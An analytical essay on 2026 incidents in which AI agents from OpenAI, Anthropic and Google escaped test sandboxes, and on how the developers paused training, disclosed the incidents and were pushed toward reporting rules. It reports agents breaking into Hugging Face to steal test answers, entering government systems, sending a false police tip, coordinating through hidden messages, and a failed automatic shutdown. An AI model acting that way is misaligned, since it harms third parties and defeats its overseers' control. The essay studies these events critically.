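
Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the summer of the incidents. The first-half figures come from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), and the first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

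| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | |
| Second | $11.56 billion | 145% |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's sales growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, when newspapers covered the incidents. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion. The slowdown may not be a penalty for the incidents, since thezvi attributes it to stronger competition, disappointing models, customers' objections to how one model retained their data, and perhaps the season. The $81 billion annual rate that Anthropic reported for October implies that sales that month were about a fifth above the third quarter's monthly average.

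OpenAI is a useful comparison because its agents were involved in the summer's best-known incident. If business customers had been leaving developers over such incidents, OpenAI should have lost at least as much business as Anthropic. But an OpenAI spokesperson said that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. This is the company's own claim, and a few cautious customers could still have left.

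OpenAI's growth then stopped. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that the company had ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about 20 percent below its target, and attributed much of the shortfall to a weak reception for its newest model, GPT-6.2. Axios had reported almost $70 billion in September, so either one of the figures is wrong or the two were calculated differently. OpenAI was also seeking to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. The reported reasons are commercial, and nothing in the reporting links the lower valuation to safety.

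Anthropic's share offering raised a record $93.5 billion, including the extra shares the banks took. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, before the incidents became public, and at $83 a share it was worth about $1.5 trillion. It might have been worth more without the incidents. But its value was about 40 times its sales over the previous year, and depended mostly on how fast investors expected the company to grow. A small change in that expectation could completely hide the cost of the incidents.

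### Immaterial, or someone else's problem

Investors may have decided that the incidents did not matter financially. The models broke into a few outside systems during tests, and even $1 billion in compensation and lost contracts would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's value. If so, the market worked as it should, and a more serious incident would produce a larger fall.

The other reading is that investors expect the harm to fall on people outside the company. The agents entered the systems of third parties, and the research on pollution showed that suppliers and lenders have little selfish reason to react to third-party harm. Limited liability strengthens this effect when the possible harm is very large, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth.

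Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $15 billion, or 1 percent of the company's value. The risk should therefore lower the share price by at most 1 percent. An investor could take Anthropic's warning about existential risk seriously and still pay almost full price for the shares.

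Pension funds and index funds, however, have a financial reason to want more caution than Anthropic's share price alone would justify, because they own shares in thousands of companies and a catastrophe would damage all of them. But they cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, and funds that track an index cannot easily sell their shares.

The two readings imply different reactions to a change in the law. If a new statute made developers pay for harm to outsiders and carry insurance, investors who considered the risk trivial would hardly respond, while those who had expected others to bear it would value the shares less. Both readings can be true. The first seems more likely for the incidents so far, because their direct costs were small next to the developers' sales. The second could apply to a catastrophe, and Anthropic's own statement that it might not be able to buy enough insurance supports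 it.

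## What AI developers changed after the agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training and testing after the summer's incidents, in some cases for weeks, though they had little financial reason to. Sales at both companies kept growing, and investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares. The order of events gives some idea why they stopped.

Most of the incidents began while developers were training or testing models. Developers do this by running many copies of a model as agents, often in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In the incidents below, agents reached real systems that belonged to someone else.

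| Incident | Who was affected | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 10–13 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face and the owners of four accounts elsewhere | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | 8 days until OpenAI admitted its role |
| Medicare statistics portal, 19 June (OpenAI) | Services Australia, a government agency | Australia's prime minister, in September | 83 days until OpenAI told the agency |
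| Hacking tests, from January (Anthropic) | Four organisations | Anthropic, in July and September | At least three months for the earliest cases |
| False tip and visa forms, from May (Anthropic) | Philadelphia police, the State Department and other agencies | Anthropic and the police, in October | Up to five months |
| Break-ins earlier in 2026 (Google) | Three companies | A report that Google confirmed | Unknown |

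### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to find the answers to a hacking test they were meant to solve themselves. They reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, The Record reports, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. The agents also used four accounts on other services, according to OpenAI (2026).

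Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity inside the company. Staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July.

Reporters mostly asked about what OpenAI had not disclosed. The Record pointed out that the company had not said what data the agents reached or how long they had access. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities, but the FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also demanded the agents' complete records and $100 million of computing for cyber defence (Shah, 2026).

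OpenAI itself gave the fullest account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. It disclosed that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says that the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of these messages, and that hacking tests were running again by 8 July. Axios drew attention to this failure with the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but it was reporting OpenAI's own finding. The measures OpenAI announced on 26 August did not include the $100 million.

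### The Medicare portal

The agent that entered the Australian portal had been researching medical spending, so not every incident came from a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account of the emails that the government released in November. The agent retrieved public and non-public data on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of old training and test runs. It told Services Australia 29 days after that, through an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's staff opened the message about a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

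The government was also slow to tell the public. On 18 September an official said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. A ministerial adviser had read that morning that OpenAI was disclosing six other incidents, and wanted to know whether it would disclose this one too. The officials rated the breach "low impact", but the prime minister's office knew about it by the next day.

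Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the breach and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). Reporters also published the text of OpenAI's email, which ABC News had obtained.

OpenAI also disclosed that week that its agents had accessed websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau, and had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites in 53 instances, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The image leak is one of the few incidents in this series that harmed a developer's own customers.

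### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic began looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In the most serious one, a model got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything.

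The search had missed some records. SecurityWeek reports that in August, while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which dated from January. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately disclosed on 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests.

In October Anthropic disclosed a different set of incidents. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that one model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and that others filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. Anthropic's report did not name the agencies, so reporters and the police supplied much of the detail.

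News outlets disagree about how long Anthropic kept quiet. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* says the company hid the tip from police for more than two months. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, citing Axios, says Anthropic only detected the incidents in late September. If the second account is right, most of the delay came from failing to notice the incidents rather than concealment.

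Much less is public about the other developers. Tom's Hardware mentions only that Google confirmed a report that its Gemini models had hacked three companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). It is not clear from his statement alone whether an incident or a test caused the delay, or whether the model was simply running late.

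### The pauses

Several of the measures below concern reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Measure | How long it lasted | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs that use code or internet tools, July | Lifted one workload at a time | Its own alert and Hugging Face's announcement |
| OpenAI pauses RL training of models meant for release, announced 18 August | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Hugging Face, and a finding about its Astra model |
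| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models, September | No fixed end | Its own alert on 20 September, and news about government websites |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Planned October release dropped | Its own tests |
| Anthropic stops hacking tests, 23 July | Over by 31 August | Its own search, prompted by OpenAI's admission |
| Anthropic pauses riskier RL environments, summer | Several weeks, longer for some | Its own incidents |
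| Anthropic turns off live internet access in internal tests, by October | No end announced | Its findings about forms and tips |

OpenAI's August pause was short. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the largest run restarted on 28 August, two days after the company published its findings. By 9 September a senator had described GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's newest model, so the pause cannot have delayed that release for long.

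Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2, before the end of the year.

Some of the lasting measures cost money every day. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing being monitored, so $1 million of model use would require another $200,000 for monitoring. OpenAI also said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching old records for incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Over a year, that would be roughly $180 million, or 0.4 percent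 of the $50 billion in annualised revenue the company reportedly had in November.

Anthropic tightened its tests in similar ways. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new system that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. The company also asked outside testers to check that each test is properly sealed and can be solved, because agents often look for a workaround when a task is impossible.

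OpenAI's September incident was an early test of its August reforms, and it showed that the company had become better at detecting problems but not yet at stopping them. OpenAI had promised that staff would stop a suspicious run unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. On 20 September, the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

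### What outsiders could check

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. This work gave outsiders evidence beyond OpenAI's own account, but it covered what had gone wrong in July and could not confirm that the new controls worked.

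It is also unclear how much access the reviewers had. In a letter to Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures, and wrote that changes to Astra had made it harder to audit.

In September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator present during training could see a problem before the company decides whether to disclose it, but the public would benefit only if the evaluator were free to publish the results.

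Anthropic has published some evidence of improvement from its own tests. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, tried to get around its boundaries about 85 percent less often than two earlier models.

### Who or what caused the changes

Most of the pauses came after a company's own staff or software had found a problem. Some of Anthropic's work began well before any of these stories. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, because its checks were falling behind. OpenAI also took a misbehaving internal model offline and voluntarily reported it before admitting the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, praised the company for doing so. Coverage of the later incidents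 cannot have caused these actions by either company.

Internal findings did not always lead OpenAI to stop testing, though. Testing continued after staff saw warning signs in May, and it resumed soon after they repaired a damaged system in July. Only a more serious security alert, on 19 July, led the company to begin halting its hacking tests. It did not link its agents to the Hugging Face incident until the next day, so Hugging Face's announcement probably did not cause those first halts.

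The public announcement probably made OpenAI disclose faster. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim was already talking to the press, and OpenAI admitted its role one day after linking its agents to the incident. It waited at least 29 days to notify Services Australia of the Medicare breach, which the agency did not know about. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The Medicare breach was less serious, which may explain part of the difference.

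Anthropic is a partial exception, because it disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them, even though the victims it contacted hadn't noticed them. But it was looking for the kind of failure OpenAI had just admitted, and its testing contractor also knew what had happened, so hiding the cases would have been risky. OpenAI's admission was enough to prompt Anthropic's search, and Anthropic's staff did not need press coverage to learn of it.

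Employees' influence was less visible. After the Hugging Face attack, safety experts signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called for companies and countries to coordinate on the speed of AI development. Anthropic says that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders signed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used similar language when the company announced its August pause, but a pause at one company does not provide the coordination the letter called for. The letter is also hard to read as pressure from staff if senior leaders signed it too.

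Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four people in ethics and safety roles who had recently left OpenAI. Such departures could worry managers, as they seem to have done in 2024, when OpenAI changed its exit agreements. But a list of departures does not show why people left.

OpenAI's own written rules may also explain the August pause. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage dangerous capabilities. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

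OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but wrote in another statement that it had paused RL training "after the recent Hugging Face incident" to honour a commitment to slow down when necessary. Companies have a reason to present a pause as their own policy, so their explanations are weaker evidence than the dates, though here the dates fit both causes.

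The September pause is just as hard to attribute. OpenAI stopped the faulty run on 20 September because of the alert, before the Medicare story broke. Several days later, it extended the pause to all training and tool use for its most capable models. By then Albanese had criticised the company, and it admitted accessing American government sites at around the same time. The news may have contributed to the decision to extend the pause.

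There is little evidence that customers or investors caused these changes. The Pentagon boycott was about a different issue, business customers mostly added their own supervision, and Anthropic's shares did not begin trading until November.

### Where coverage probably mattered

Coverage most influenced how companies disclose incidents and notify the people affected. By early September there was new public evidence that OpenAI's agents had used public websites, including a wiki, to coordinate, which the company had not mentioned in its earlier account. Senator Blumenthal learned of this from the public evidence rather than from OpenAI, and in a letter of 9 September he called it a more extensive campaign than the company had previously disclosed.

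OpenAI replied that it had treated the wiki activity as another example of a problem it had already described in its research. It then acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such behaviour, and said it was working on one, according to SiliconANGLE. By 18 September it had set deadlines of six business days for publishing incidents that were ready for disclosure and twelve for those needing a minor investigation.

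OpenAI made this change only after outsiders had exposed the gap, and had shown no sign of planning it before. The change also cost much less than stopping a training run. The Medicare affair led to a similar promise. Kwon told the inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had learned to notify victims even with partial information, and Anthropic said it would tell Australian authorities within days. Albanese's criticism and the inquiry probably mattered more than the newspapers, but officials were acting on a widely followed story.

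Reporters also gave the public a better idea of the scale of the problem. Axios reported on 26 September that developers and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, although many were failed attempts or harmless. OpenAI's own count of affected outsiders grew. In July the company named Hugging Face and mentioned a handful of accounts on other services. On 25 September it said it had notified "dozens of third parties", and by 6 October the figure was more than 100 organisations.

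### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Critical coverage did not change a decision that mattered more commercially. A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Critics noticed at once, and the newsletter Transformer described the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), but Anthropic did not restore the pledge.

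In the cost condition, B was very large because a developer that stopped while its competitors continued could lose billions in sales. L was small because the change had not yet harmed anyone, and customers who cared about safety had few better choices. Press attention also shifted quickly. Three days later, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis, and many people who might have criticised the company downloaded Claude to support it.

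When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to the Hindustan Times. The company then delayed its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that it can still pause without a pledge to do so. But Anthropic decides when Amodei's promise applies. With a written threshold, a reporter or an employee can point out that the company has crossed it, as OpenAI's framework allowed in August.

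### Whether criticism discourages disclosure

Companies that disclose their own failures often get little credit for it. Some commentators saw OpenAI's admission in July as an advertisement for how powerful its models were. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, as writing that "the PR spin is a little too clean". The criticism was harsher by September, when Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*, accused the company of stalling and called on the authorities to shut it down temporarily.

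If honesty brings only bad press, a company may decide to say less next time. Suppose it finds an incident that nobody else knows about. Disclosing it will cost D. If the company stays silent, there is a chance q that the incident comes out anyway, at a cost of E. Disclosing is the cheaper choice when

D < q × E

The table uses invented figures to show how large q has to be.

| | D | E | Company discloses if q is above |
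|---|---|---|---|
| Mild coverage | $10 million | $40 million | 25% |
| Harsher coverage of companies that disclose | $20 million | $40 million | 50% |
| Harsher coverage of both disclosure and concealment | $20 million | $80 million | 25% |
| As above, plus a $120 million fine for concealment | $20 million | $200 million | 10% |

Harsh coverage therefore discourages disclosure only if reporters treat an honest company almost as badly as one that hid the facts. Marcus complained mostly about delay and vague wording, and he thought Anthropic was in less trouble than OpenAI. Such criticism raises E as well as D.

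Both companies kept disclosing incidents after the bad press of July and August, which is evidence against the fear that criticism makes companies stop disclosing. But we don't know how many incidents they kept to themselves. They also had reason to think that q, the chance of a hidden incident coming out anyway, was fairly high by then, because outside reviewers were reading their records and more than 100 organisations were receiving notices. A company that had never admitted an incident might respond differently.

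Mandatory reporting would penalize companies that stay silent about incidents and protect those that disclose them. Now, a developer that searches its records thoroughly looks worse than a competitor that does not. If every developer had to report, journalists could compare them more fairly. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome such a rule.

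However, a duty to report known incidents does not require a company to look for them. Anthropic had to search more than 141,000 test runs to find three break-ins, and still missed one. A developer that kept poor records, or never searched them, could truthfully say it had little to report. A useful rule would also have to require monitoring and let outsiders inspect the records.

The public may not learn of a breach even if the developer tells the victim. The Australian officials wanted to control when the breach became known. A hacked company may prefer silence for the same reasons as the developer, especially if its own security was weak.

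### The reporting duty announced in October

On 10 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, responded to Anthropic's latest disclosures. It said AI companies must report security incidents immediately, notify those affected and repair the damage, and called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. Jay Clayton, who leads the group and is also director of national intelligence, demanded full transparency from Anthropic.

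The October statement requiring AI companies to report incidents sounds much stricter than the accord that six technology companies had signed at the White House on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though it includes audits and outside evaluations. But according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the October statement did not specify how the government would check compliance or what would happen to companies that did not comply. RMF24 also found no stated penalty for late reports.

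TRT Haber called the statement the start of mandatory accountability, which overstates the evidence. A task force can announce a duty, but a court would ask which law created it. In the example above, the fine for concealment is zero until the government names one. The warning may still influence developers, because they want federal contracts and have reason to fear worse treatment from an administration they have embarrassed.

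Australia's government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. It is also examining whether the Medicare breach broke existing law.
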